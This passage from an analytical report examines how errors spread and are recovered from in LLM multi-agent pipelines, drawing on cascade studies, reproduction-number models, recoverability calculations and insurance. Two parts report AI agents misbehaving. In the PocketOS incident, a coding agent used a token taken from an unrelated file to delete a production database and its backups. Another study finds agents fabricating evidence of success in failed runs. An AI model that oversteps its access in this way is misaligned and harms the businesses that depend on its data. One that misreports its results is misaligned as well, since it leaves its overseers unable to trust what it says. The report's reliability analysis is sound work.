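Some studies measure transmission without paired runs, by comparing the number of errors at the start and end of a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer a factual question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They scored each answer for unsupported or false claims and divided the last score by the first. This amplification factor was 0.837 for two agents and 0.645 for three, which suggests that errors shrink along the chain.

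But the models seem to have been in the same order every time. GPT-5.3's average score is exactly the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's is exactly the average for third agents. The fall could therefore come partly from ending with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order of the three models, the final score ranged from 0.263 with LLaMA last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last.

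The varied orders allow a better comparison because GPT-5.3 went first in some and last in others. It scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326–0.338 when it went last, after two other models had answered. That is a reduction of about 20%, compared with the 35% implied by the factor of 0.645.

Only part of that reduction comes from correction. When Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one agent to the next, they classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened and 21.3% as preserved errors. Another 11.4% had disappeared and 7.3% had become worse. Factual accuracy fell slightly in chains of three agents, from 78.9% to 76.9%. An agent can lower its error score by saying less, but that would not help a company that needs a price for every product.

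Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, they cite a study by Barrak as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors.

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) arranged GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight sequences of planner, executor and critic. The planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, and the other two could change it. Barrak reports repair rates between 1.3% and 10.0%. These percentages match whole numbers of questions if the denominator is every question the agent handled in AGIEval, one of the three question sets, including those already answered correctly. The share of wrong answers that later agents repaired was much higher.

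One can recover it from Barrak's error counts and final accuracies. (Barrak gives two accuracies for one sequence on LogiQA, and the table uses the one that corresponds to a whole number of questions.)

| Question set | Planner's wrong answers | Wrong final answers | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (standardized tests) | 377 | 228 | 40% |
| PythonIO (programming) | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 478 | 427 | 11% |

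Which model made the error mattered even more. On AGIEval, later agents removed a net 61% of GPT-4o's errors, 18% of Claude's and 2% of Gemini's.

The 98% figure may overstate how many of Gemini's errors passed to the next agent. The questions Gemini got wrong were probably hard, and the later agents might have got them wrong without seeing its answer. Barrak's study has no clean runs that could separate errors passed between agents from errors caused by hard questions. Counts of natural errors generally have this problem. Paired runs avoid it because the experimenter chooses where the error goes.

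*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. The factor of 17.2 can't be a transmission coefficient, because the independent agents in the study don't exchange messages.

### Reusing a coefficient

There is little evidence that a company could apply one transmission coefficient to many agents, as a bank can apply one recovery rate to many similar loans. The effect of the ten recall comments on the first agent varied fourfold between models, from 0.07 for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pairing of models also matters, since an agent repeated the judgement it received in 76% of cases when the sender used the same model and in 53% when the sender used a different one.

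The format of a message can change a coefficient even when the model stays the same. When Hsu and colleagues removed the reasons from the messages and left only the judgement and the sender's confidence, later agents departed from their own evidence-based judgement by an average of 0.021, down from 0.097. A price sent by the extractor without reasons could have much more influence than these opinions did, because the pricing agent has no independent view of what the product costs.

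Coefficients also depend on the kind of error. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), the share of errors detected at the first stage ranged from 49.3% (Llama-3-70B) to 85.6% (Qwen3.5-397B) for false dollar amounts, and from 71.4% to 98.0% for false percentages. A coefficient measured on one kind of number with an old model could therefore be far too high for another kind with a newer model.

Yu and colleagues fitted separate REPA maps for each model and workflow, using 100 questions that their benchmark sets aside in each setting. The similar correlations across models therefore suggest that the method can be reused, but they don't show whether the coefficients can. The team tested only Qwen models and left other model families and workflows that change while running to future research.

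The company would have to measure its own agents and repeat the measurements after changing a model, a prompt or a message format. Yu and colleagues chose 100 measurements per agent as a practical number. With 100, the uncertainty of an estimate was about a fifth of what it was with five, roughly the improvement expected for any average. Running 100 pairs of runs for each of the company's three connections would take 600 runs for every kind of error it wanted to study.

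## When errors multiply across the network

The extractor agent can pass on a misread price in full and still have it in its own table, so an error among agents is not conserved the way bank C's loss is.

If nobody notices the misread price, it can affect all four of the company's agents. If the pricing agent rejects it, the error affects only the extractor and the reporting agent. The first mistake is the same in both cases, so the company can't predict from its size how far the damage will spread.

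Agents in a chain can remove errors or add new ones. In the three-model chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, the share of claims that stayed wrong fell from 24.7% at the first handoff to 17.9% at the second. But later agents also distorted or needlessly removed some correct claims.

An error can also turn into another kind of error, as Yu and colleagues allow in REPA, so a simple count would mix different kinds. One way to avoid this is to follow a single false claim and count the agents that hold it.

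### The error reproduction number

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, do this with a model adapted from epidemiology. Each agent is in one of four states:

- **Susceptible:** the agent has neither the false claim nor a correction of it.
- **Exposed:** the agent has received the claim but has not used it or passed it on. (Here the word has nothing to do with the amount at stake.)
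- **Infectious:** the agent uses the claim or passes it on as true.
- **Corrected:** the agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it. An infectious agent passes the claim on until it accepts a correction. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the correction, for example when the correction is no longer in its memory. A susceptible agent can also become corrected directly by checking the fact in advance.

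The error reproduction number is the average number of further agents that one agent holding an error causes to adopt it, early in a cascade. If all agents are alike, it is

number of links × (deliveries per hour on each link ÷ correction rate per hour) × chance that a delivery leads to adoption

The correction rate is a divisor because an agent that takes longer to correct an error has more time to pass it on. At a correction rate of 0.5 per hour, an agent takes two hours on average to correct an error.

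Suppose an agent has five links, sends a false claim along each link once every two hours on average, and takes an average of two hours to correct the error. It then makes an average of one delivery per link before the correction. If 80% of recipients are susceptible and half of those adopt the claim, the chance of adoption is 40%. The error reproduction number is therefore 5 × 1 × 0.4 = 2. Correcting errors twice as fast or halving the chance of adoption would reduce it to 1.

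A new error tends to die out if each adoption causes fewer than one further adoption on average, and tends to spread at first if it causes more than one. When agents have different numbers of links, Niu and colleagues instead use the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that lists how many adoptions each agent causes at each of the others. The threshold for DebtRank, the model of losses between banks, works the same way.

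### Do extra links spread more errors?

Niu and colleagues write *τ* for the average number of deliveries on one link before correction, *q* for the chance of adoption, and *k* for the number of links per agent. Whether errors multiply as *k* increases depends on what happens to *τ*.

If each link carries a fixed number of deliveries, every new link adds more of them, and the error reproduction number is

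*q* × *τ* × *k*

In the example, going from five links to ten would double it from 2 to 4.

Alternatively, each sender may have a fixed budget of *b* deliveries to divide among its links. Each link then carries *b* ÷ *k* deliveries, and the number of links cancels out:

*q* × (*b* ÷ *k*) × *k* = *q* × *b*

With a budget of five deliveries, the number would be 2 for five links and 2 for ten.

Either convention could fit the company, depending on how it divides the work. Suppose it replaces its pricing agent with four regional ones. If the extractor sends the whole price table to all four, each extra link carries another copy of a misread price. If it sends each product to only one pricing agent, a misread price reaches one agent, however many there are. A diagram of who sends messages to whom would look the same in both cases, so the company would also have to record what each message contains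 to tell the two apart.

Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 cascades among 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents used the claim or passed it on. The table shows some of the results.

| Convention | Chance of adoption (*q*) | Links per agent | Error reproduction number | Outbreak probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deliveries per link | 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| Fixed deliveries per link | 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
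| Fixed deliveries per link | 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| Fixed deliveries per link | 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |
| Fixed sender budget | 2/3 | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 15.8–28.2% |

The probability of an outbreak doesn't jump when the error reproduction number passes one. Even at 2.40, about four in ten errors died out before reaching seven agents. With a fixed budget, the outbreak probability varied with the number of links, although the error reproduction number stayed the same.

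Links also help agents by letting them compare answers. In a model by Niu and colleagues, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. If each answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With 0.12 deliveries per link and a one-third chance of adoption, the error reproduction number stays below one if agents have at most 24 links, so 16 to 24 links would meet both requirements. If the chance of adoption is two-thirds, the limit falls to 12 links, and no network meets both.

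The voting half of this calculation is optimistic. Agents that share a model are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their answers aren't independent. They might need far more than 16 neighbours to reach 90%, or might never reach it.

### Six agents and a planted wrong answer

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3. They wrote 36 questions about fictional situations, each with two possible answers, and planted the wrong answer in one agent, which reported it to its neighbours. They ran each question in three networks, where each agent had two, four and five neighbours respectively. For 12 of the questions, they let the error spread beyond the first neighbours until it stopped.

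| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error from the first agent (average) | Share of those neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The number of adopters rose in proportion to the number of links, which is what we would expect if the first agent passes a full copy of the error to every neighbour. If the neighbours had instead split a fixed amount of influence, the share of them adopting the error would have fallen as links increased.

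The experiment can't show which convention applies to real agents, because the researchers delivered the full claim over every link. They also fixed the adoption rate at one-third in advance. They gave each agent a private source for the right answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and labelled every wrong report from a neighbour as 0.80 reliable. The model always followed the more reliable source and answered that it was unsure when the two were tied, so only the two agents in six whose private sources were rated below 0.80 could adopt the error. Niu and colleagues describe this as a test of following instructions, not an estimate of how readily agents accept one another's mistakes.

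With four or five links, the first agent passed the error to more than one other agent on average, but the error never took over the network because at most two of the other five agents could adopt it. With five links, all five also heard the error in the first step, so no agents were left to reach in a second. The error reproduction number describes the start of a cascade, when many agents have yet to be reached, and a network of six agents is too small to meet that condition.

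### Estimating the rates from a codeword

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, estimate the rates of spread and correction from what agents do. In their model, agents work in rounds. An agent that holds a false claim has a chance *β* per round of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and a chance *δ* of dropping it. The claim spreads at first if

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. If every agent reads the output of *k* others, *ρ* equals *k*. An agent holds the claim for an average of 1 ÷ *δ* rounds, so *β* × *ρ* ÷ *δ* is a version of the error reproduction number.

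To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and tracked which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network, then chose the *β* and *δ* that best reproduced the average spread. The table shows three of their four networks, with *ρ* calculated from the links.

| Network | *β* | *δ* | *ρ* | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
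| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98.2% |
| One central agent exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |

In the first network, the error reproduction number would be 0.37 × 4 ÷ 0.025, or about 59, although there are only four other agents to reach. The formula assumes that an agent keeps passing on the codeword for an average of 40 rounds and never runs out of new recipients, but the trials lasted only five rounds. In the second network, *δ* is zero, so the ratio is undefined and Xie and colleagues use the inequality instead.

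The chain has the opposite problem. Its *ρ* is zero, so it does not meet the condition for growth, but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents. The eigenvalue measures growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop. An error in a one-way chain must stop at the last agent, but it can affect every agent before it stops.

The four-agent company has no loops either, so its error reproduction number, calculated as an eigenvalue, is zero however easily errors pass between agents. The formula for a fixed budget doesn't apply because it requires every agent to have a recipient, and the reporting and ordering agents have none. The company can instead add up the probabilities that an error travels along each path. If each handoff passes on an error 60% of the time, a mistake by the extractor has a 60% chance of reaching the pricing agent, the same chance of reaching the reporting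 agent, and a 36% chance of reaching the ordering agent. On average, it affects 1.56 other agents.

A loop would form if the extractor also had to read the order confirmations that suppliers send back. If each of the three handoffs still passed on an error 60% of the time, an error would return to the extractor 21.6% of the time and could start another circuit. The errors would eventually stop as long as each circuit produced less than one new error on average.

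A codeword is also an unusual error because it has no meaning. An agent therefore has no reason to doubt it, which may be why the fitted values of *δ* are close to zero. The experiment measures how readily agents repeat text but provides little information about how often they correct a false claim.

Xie and colleagues also tried a more realistic error, an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source. They put it in the first agent's instructions in six common frameworks for building groups of agents, using three or four agents in each. In five frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run, and in the sixth it reached 89.2% on average. These figures are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mistake, because the first agent received the notice as an instruction.

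The infection rate depended heavily on where the error started. In two frameworks with a central agent, the rate was 100% when the error started with that agent. When it started with one of the other agents, the rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A single threshold for the whole network can't capture this difference.

### When the diagonal decides the verdict

The conclusion of *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) depends on how much of its own state an agent keeps from one round to the next. Liu studied three agents, all using a DeepSeek model, that judged one another's answers. The agents spread a preference for a way of reasoning, such as working step by step, not a factual error.

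Each agent had weights that determined how often it used each of five strategies. It produced two answers, and another agent, the judge, chose the better one. The winning strategy's weight then rose by 8% and the losing strategy's fell by 4%. After 20 evaluations, Liu measured how far the weights had moved relative to their original size. The averages for the six pairs of judge and judged agent ranged from 0.143 to 0.304.

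Liu put these six numbers in a matrix and set the diagonal entries, which represent each agent's effect on itself, to one. The largest eigenvalue was 1.391. Liu treats a value above one as a sign of a cascade, in which the agents' preferences reinforce one another.

But with ones on the diagonal, three agents that all influence one another always score above one, however weak the influence. Liu acknowledges that this makes the test "nearly tautological" and recommends using zeros in future, which lowers the score to 0.391. If the threshold is still one, the lower score changes the classification, although Liu maintains that it stays the same.

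The two versions make opposite assumptions about memory. With ones, an agent keeps all of its existing preference in every round and adds whatever it absorbs from the others. With zeros, it keeps nothing, and its next state comes entirely from the others. The formula from Xie and colleagues covers both cases and everything in between:

growth per round = (1 − *δ*) + influence of the other agents

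The influence of the others is 0.391 here, and 1 − *δ* is the share of its own state that an agent keeps.

| Share of its own state an agent keeps | Growth per round | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.391 | Grows |
| 80% | 1.191 | Grows |
| 60.9% | 1.000 | Stays the same |
| 50% | 0.891 | Fades |
| 0% | 0.391 | Fades |

So the preference grows if agents lose less than 39.1% of it per round of 20 evaluations. Liu did not measure this loss, so we can't tell from the data whether the network would cascade. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) has the same issue. It uses one matrix to update every agent's state each round and also sets the threshold at one, which is meaningful only if the matrix's diagonal contains the share that agents keep.

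Liu's measurements are also noisy. When coin flips replaced the judges, the largest eigenvalue was still about 1.19, which would count as a cascade even though coin flips have no preference to pass on. The coin flips moved the weights slightly more than real judges did in one comparison (0.169 against 0.149) and less in another (0.134 against 0.202). Neither difference was statistically significant.

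Liu also tested the prediction directly by letting all three agents judge one another for 20 rounds. The diversity of their strategies, measured by entropy, fell by 0.9–1.6%. Liu takes this as confirmation of a cascade, but the agents started with equal weights on all five strategies, where entropy is at its maximum, so any change in the weights would have lowered it. Liu ran the test only once.

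When Liu arranged the agents in a chain, only about 1.3% of the original preference remained after three handoffs. In Xie and colleagues' chain, the codeword reached 92% of the agents. An agent either repeats a codeword or leaves it out, whereas each judge in Liu's chain shifts the next agent's preferences only partway. Chains therefore don't always suppress errors. A misread price is more like the codeword, because an agent that copies the price copies all of it.

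### Counting agents instead of damage

Xie and colleagues model the share of agents that hold a false claim at each point in time, and Niu and colleagues model the probability that a false claim reaches a given number of agents. A company could use these models to compare ways of connecting agents, or to estimate how much a faster correction process would reduce the chance of an outbreak.

Neither output includes the size of the error. An agent either holds the claim or doesn't, so a price wrong by a cent counts the same as one wrong by $90. Both models also follow only one claim at a time. If the misread price leads to a bad order, someone has to decide whether the ordering agent holds the same error. Xie and colleagues say an agent does if its action depends on the false claim, but their codeword test looked only for exact copies.

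All agents also count equally. Suppose one error affects the extractor and the reporting agent, and another affects the pricing agent and the ordering agent. Each error reaches half of the company's agents, but the first puts a false figure in a report, while the second could lead to $20,000 of wrong orders in a day. Diem and colleagues weighted firms by sales, and weighting the agents would similarly separate these two cases. The company would first have to decide how many dollars of wrong orders are as serious as one false report.

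## How much of the damage can be undone

The models of spread count an agent as recovered once it accepts a correction, but the company may still face the effects of what its agents did before then. If the pricing agent corrects a misread price at noon, an order that the ordering agent placed at ten because of that price still stands.

Recoverability is how much of the damage the company can undo. It equals the chance of timely detection times the chance of repair, and it falls as time passes and as more agents use the output.

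### Hours and copies

Suppose the ordering agent orders 1,000 units instead of 100. The supplier will nearly always cancel an order if asked within the hour, will often cancel it if asked later the same day, and will rarely take goods back after that. The table compares two ways of checking orders, using invented figures.

| When someone finds the mistake | Chance of undoing it | Share found then, with frequent checks | Share found then, with infrequent checks |
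|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 95% | 30% | 10% |
| Later the same day | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Later the same week | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Never | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The company finds 90% of the mistakes whether its checks are frequent or infrequent, but recoverability is 54.5% with frequent checks and 32.5% with infrequent ones. We calculate recoverability by multiplying each share of the mistakes by the chance of undoing them and adding the results. To estimate it, the company has to record when each mistake happened and when someone found it.

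Reuse makes repair harder because the company has to correct every copy. A misread price can end up in the extractor's table, the price list, the managers' report and an order. Suppose the company has an 80% chance of detecting the mistake in time, and then a 90% chance of correcting each copy, independently of the others. The chance of fully correcting the error is 72% with one copy, 52% with four and 28% with ten.

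The average share of copies corrected stays at 72% regardless of the number of copies. This average is the better measure if each copy does separate damage, as when four customers each receive a wrong quote. If agents read one another's records, a single remaining copy can restart the spread, so the chance of correcting every copy matters more.

### A recovery rate without a known total

A lender knows what a failed borrower owed and can count the money that comes back. The money may take years to arrive, but the lender can discount it for the delay. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of 60 in three years is worth about 52 today.

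A company that uses agents often doesn't know the total damage, because errors that nobody finds, such as a wrong price, never enter its records. A recovery rate based on incident reports therefore covers only detected failures. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) defines recovery success as the share of detected failures that a system repairs. If a system has 100 failures, detects 10 and repairs 9, its recovery success is 90%, but its recoverability, the share of all failures that it repairs, is 9%.

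Some errors also disappear without anybody detecting them. For example, the extractor might read a new invoice the next day and overwrite the wrong price. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts an agent as having recovered if it makes a mistake and still solves the task, whether or not it detected the mistake. Multiplying the detection rate by the repair rate leaves out undetected recoveries, so it underestimates recovery where they are common.

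### Retry, rollback, compensation and permanent harm

What "repair" means depends on what the agent did.

| Case | Example | What it requires | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful retry | The extractor's request times out, and a second request works | The first attempt changed nothing, or repeating it is harmless | A delay |
| Rollback | The company restores yesterday's price table | An earlier copy that the agent could not alter | Loss of correct changes made since then |
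| Compensation | The company returns goods from a wrong order | Cooperation from the supplier | Fees and delays |
| Permanent harm | An agent emails customer records to a stranger or makes an irrevocable payment | No repair exists | All of the harm |

Compensation means taking a new action to offset an earlier one, and it often restores only part of the loss. If the supplier has a 90% chance of taking the goods back and keeps 15% of the price when it does, the company can expect to recover 76.5% of what it paid. For compensation, the second factor in recoverability should be the expected share of the damage repaired, not the probability of a repair.

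Neither money set aside in advance nor fast detection can make leaked data private again. Fast detection can still prevent further harm, for instance by stopping a second payment.

Read-only access doesn't rule out permanent harm. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that it limits what an agent can change, but anything the agent can read may still leave through its output. One mistake can also fall under several cases. If the ordering agent sends a customer's address to the wrong supplier as part of an order, the company can cancel the order, but the supplier has still seen the address.

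### Measured and assumed retries

Babu and Agrawal tested software that chooses a repair according to the type of failure. For example, it retries after a timeout but fetches new data when its data are out of date. On 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tool faults, it completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for a system that only retried and 70.1% for one that made no repairs.

Most of these runs needed no repair. The published recovery rates are only 27.6% for the new software and 24.0% for retrying, apparently because they are percentages of all runs, not just the runs with detected failures. If so, the new software repaired about 96% of the runs that needed it, and retrying repaired about 81%.

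Choosing the right repair mattered most when attempts were limited. In a separate test that allowed one repair attempt, the new software completed 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for retrying. With five attempts, the figures were 100% and 99.2%.

In another test, the tools returned plausible but wrong values without an error message. Systems that didn't check the content of the results never recovered, because nothing triggered a repair. Adding a verifier that checked the content raised success to 100%. Babu and Agrawal caution that this result applies only to the kinds of fault they simulated. Their tasks also had known answers, while a company processing a new invoice doesn't have a known answer to check against.

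They also tried the verifier with a live AI model, in 30 runs with it and 30 without. The percentages they report imply that without the verifier, the system detected failures in 6 runs and repaired 5, and with it, the system detected and repaired 14. But the number of successful runs only rose from 29 to 30, so most of the extra repairs probably made no difference to the final answer.

Some benchmarks set the chance of repair in advance. Gupta labels each fault by whether a retry can succeed. For example, a temporary rate limit counts as recoverable, while an account suspension does not.

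The fault injector that Rabanser and colleagues used assumes a recovery probability of 0.3 + 0.2*i* on attempt *i*, with up to three attempts. If *i* starts at zero, the chances are 30%, 50% and 70%, and 89.5% of faults clear within three attempts. If *i* starts at one, 98.5% do. Neither figure is evidence of how often real tools recover. The assumption also affects the robustness score, which divides accuracy with faults by accuracy without them. A higher assumed probability could raise an agent's score even if the agent hadn't improved.

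### When nobody knows whether an action happened

Suppose the ordering agent sends an order, and the connection drops before the supplier confirms it. Sending the order again could produce two orders, and doing nothing could leave the company with none. A common solution is to make the action idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. For instance, the supplier's system could ignore a second order with the same order number.

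*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows that preventing duplicate actions does not establish whether the action happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, many with a deliberate crash or other fault. The agents' actions, such as updating a support ticket, came from recorded model responses, so every version of the software was tested on the same actions.

The full version records each action before sending it and attaches an identifier that the receiving system recognises. After a crash, it checks with the receiving system whether the action took effect, a step called reconciliation. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, this version never carried out an action twice, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times.

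Without reconciliation, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 trials in which the crash came just after the action, the software could not tell whether the action had happened. In another comparison, the full version recovered in all 300 trials, and a version without the record of actions recovered in 200.

Xu's trials ran fixed software repeatedly on the same 24 cases, so rates of exactly 0% or 100% are unsurprising. The receiving system was built for the study, and a real supplier might not offer any way to check an order. The safeguards also slowed the software. The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made the full version fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

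Xu counts a recovery as successful if the software restarts and reaches the correct final state without human help. This covers recovery from interruptions, not from bad decisions. If the agent mistakenly ordered 1,000 units, the full version would ensure the supplier received that order exactly once.

### How long a mistake stays fixable

A crash is obvious at once, but other mistakes can take much longer to show. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs on command-line tasks by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the first visible sign of trouble, and the point after which the agent never recovered.

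Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, passed the point of no return by about step 12, and shown a visible sign of failure by about step 16. The window for fixing the error was often shorter than these figures suggest, with a median of one step. There was no window in 39% of failed runs, and it lasted more than ten steps in 20%.

In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

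Zhao and colleagues also had another AI model read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had already passed the point of no return. This monitor caught at most 28.8% of the cases that had passed it, and flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before that point. If only detection before that point counts as timely, recoverability with this monitor would be below 9%, even if every early warning led to a repair.

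This figure leaves out the errors that agents fix themselves. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% included at least one error that the agent recovered from. Adding these to the failed runs gives about 1,617 runs with an error, and roughly 27% of those succeeded. The short windows come only from failed runs, so they describe the errors that agents didn't fix.

Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after that point.

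The annotators judged the point of no return in hindsight. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates it by experiment, continuing runs from successive points and counting how often the agent succeeds. In 47 coding runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. This is close to the result from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median failed run had 27 steps.

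In both studies, the agent has to recover the run by itself. A person could stop the run and start again from a clean copy, losing only the work done so far. This works for tasks in an isolated test environment, but restarting the ordering agent wouldn't cancel an order it had already placed.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.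 This also erased the backups stored in that volume.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup but lost all reservations and new customer accounts added since then. On Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He expected matching payment records to missing accounts to take weeks.

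More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps offsite disaster backups for all customers, whether or not they set up their own.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Measured from the deletion, it took about two days. The second figure is the one that mattered to the rental companies, and restoring the database did not undo the Saturday they spent without records.

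The estimate of what PocketOS could recover also changed over those two days. On Saturday, the last three months of data seemed to be gone for good. In a monograph published in August, Jarmak describes what appears to be the same incident and still says that the backups could not be recovered. A database of incidents compiled from early reports could therefore understate how much of the damage can be undone.

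Much of what determined the outcome was knowable before the deletion:

| Fact | Who could have known it |
|---|---|
| Deleting a volume also deleted the backups inside it | PocketOS, from Railway's documentation |
| The token could delete production data | Railway, or PocketOS by testing the token |
| Deletions through the programming interface were immediate, though the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them | Railway |
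| Offsite disaster backups existed | Railway |
| How long it would take to restore the data | Either company, but only by rehearsing a restoration |

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but acknowledges that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious.

PocketOS could have found the weakness without predicting that the agent would search an unrelated file for a token and use it to delete a volume, which would have been much harder. Jarmak recommends attempting forbidden actions with the agent's ordinary credentials, checking that the system refuses them, and repeating the test whenever permissions change. Jarmak also advises that no credential the agent can reach should be able to delete backups.

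Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would have left him nearly two days to undo it.

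## Putting a money value on agent failures

The measures so far come in different units, such as agent-hours for a halt and the number of agents reached for a spreading error. Money could replace these units, and one practical reason to use it is that courts, insurers and contracts already put prices on failures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 public events, most with a published cost. Air Canada lost $812 after its chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds, and lawyers paid a $5,000 sanction for citing court cases an AI model had made up. The payments company Change Healthcare projected a cost of $2.3 billion from a cyberattack.

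A money value also lets a company compare the loss from a failure with the cost of preventing it. But one failure can have several values: what the company lost, what its insurer pays, and what the supplier at fault owes under its contract.

### From an event to a payment

An insurer starts with the customer's loss. This can include lost revenue, extra costs such as overtime and repairs, and liability, meaning what the customer owes to people it has harmed. The insurer then applies the terms of the policy. A waiting period excludes the first hours of an interruption, the deductible is the part of the loss that the customer keeps, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the covered loss exceeds the deductible,

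payment = the smaller of (covered loss − deductible) and the limit

Suppose a 20-hour outage costs a company $5,000 an hour, or $100,000. If its insurance policy has an eight-hour waiting period, only the last 12 hours count, or $60,000. A $10,000 deductible reduces this to $50,000, and a $40,000 limit caps the payment. The company bears the other $60,000. The payment moves part of the loss to the insurer, so a model that added it to the company's full $100,000 would count $40,000 twice. Under the same policy, the extractor agent's six-hour halt would lead to no payment because it is shorter than the waiting period.

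The policy also has to cover the cause of the loss. Cappelletti (2024) explains in *CrowdStrike Disruption* that some cyber policies cover only malicious acts, and that business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage to the customer's property.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers. About 8.5 million devices crashed and restarted in a loop. This was common exposure, because one supplier's fault reached every affected company directly.

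Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures against outages, put the average loss at $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. These averages must cover only the 125 companies the outage affected, because $5.4 billion spread over all 500 would be about $11 million each.

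Revenue was a poor predictor of losses. Six airlines with combined revenue of $187 billion lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers with revenue of $3.4 trillion lost $36 million. As a share of revenue, the airlines' loss was more than 400 times the manufacturers'. Healthcare and banking companies bore 57% of the total loss but earned 20% of the revenue.

The $5.4 billion figure leaves out smaller companies, companies outside the US, and businesses that lost money because a supplier or customer was down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, cites estimates of tens of billions of dollars for the whole US. These estimates don't conflict with the $5.4 billion figure, because they cover a different group of companies.

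A supplier's liability under a contract can be much smaller than the customer's losses. Delta Air Lines, which was still cancelling flights five days after the outage, claimed losses of $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. Cappelletti notes that software agreements often cap the supplier's liability at the price of the software.

### What insurers expected to pay

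Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the $5.4 billion loss, because large companies keep much of the risk themselves and buy limits that are low compared with what an outage can cost. Waiting periods also reduced payments. CFO Brew (2024) reported that these typically last four to 12 hours and that many organisations were running again before theirs expired.

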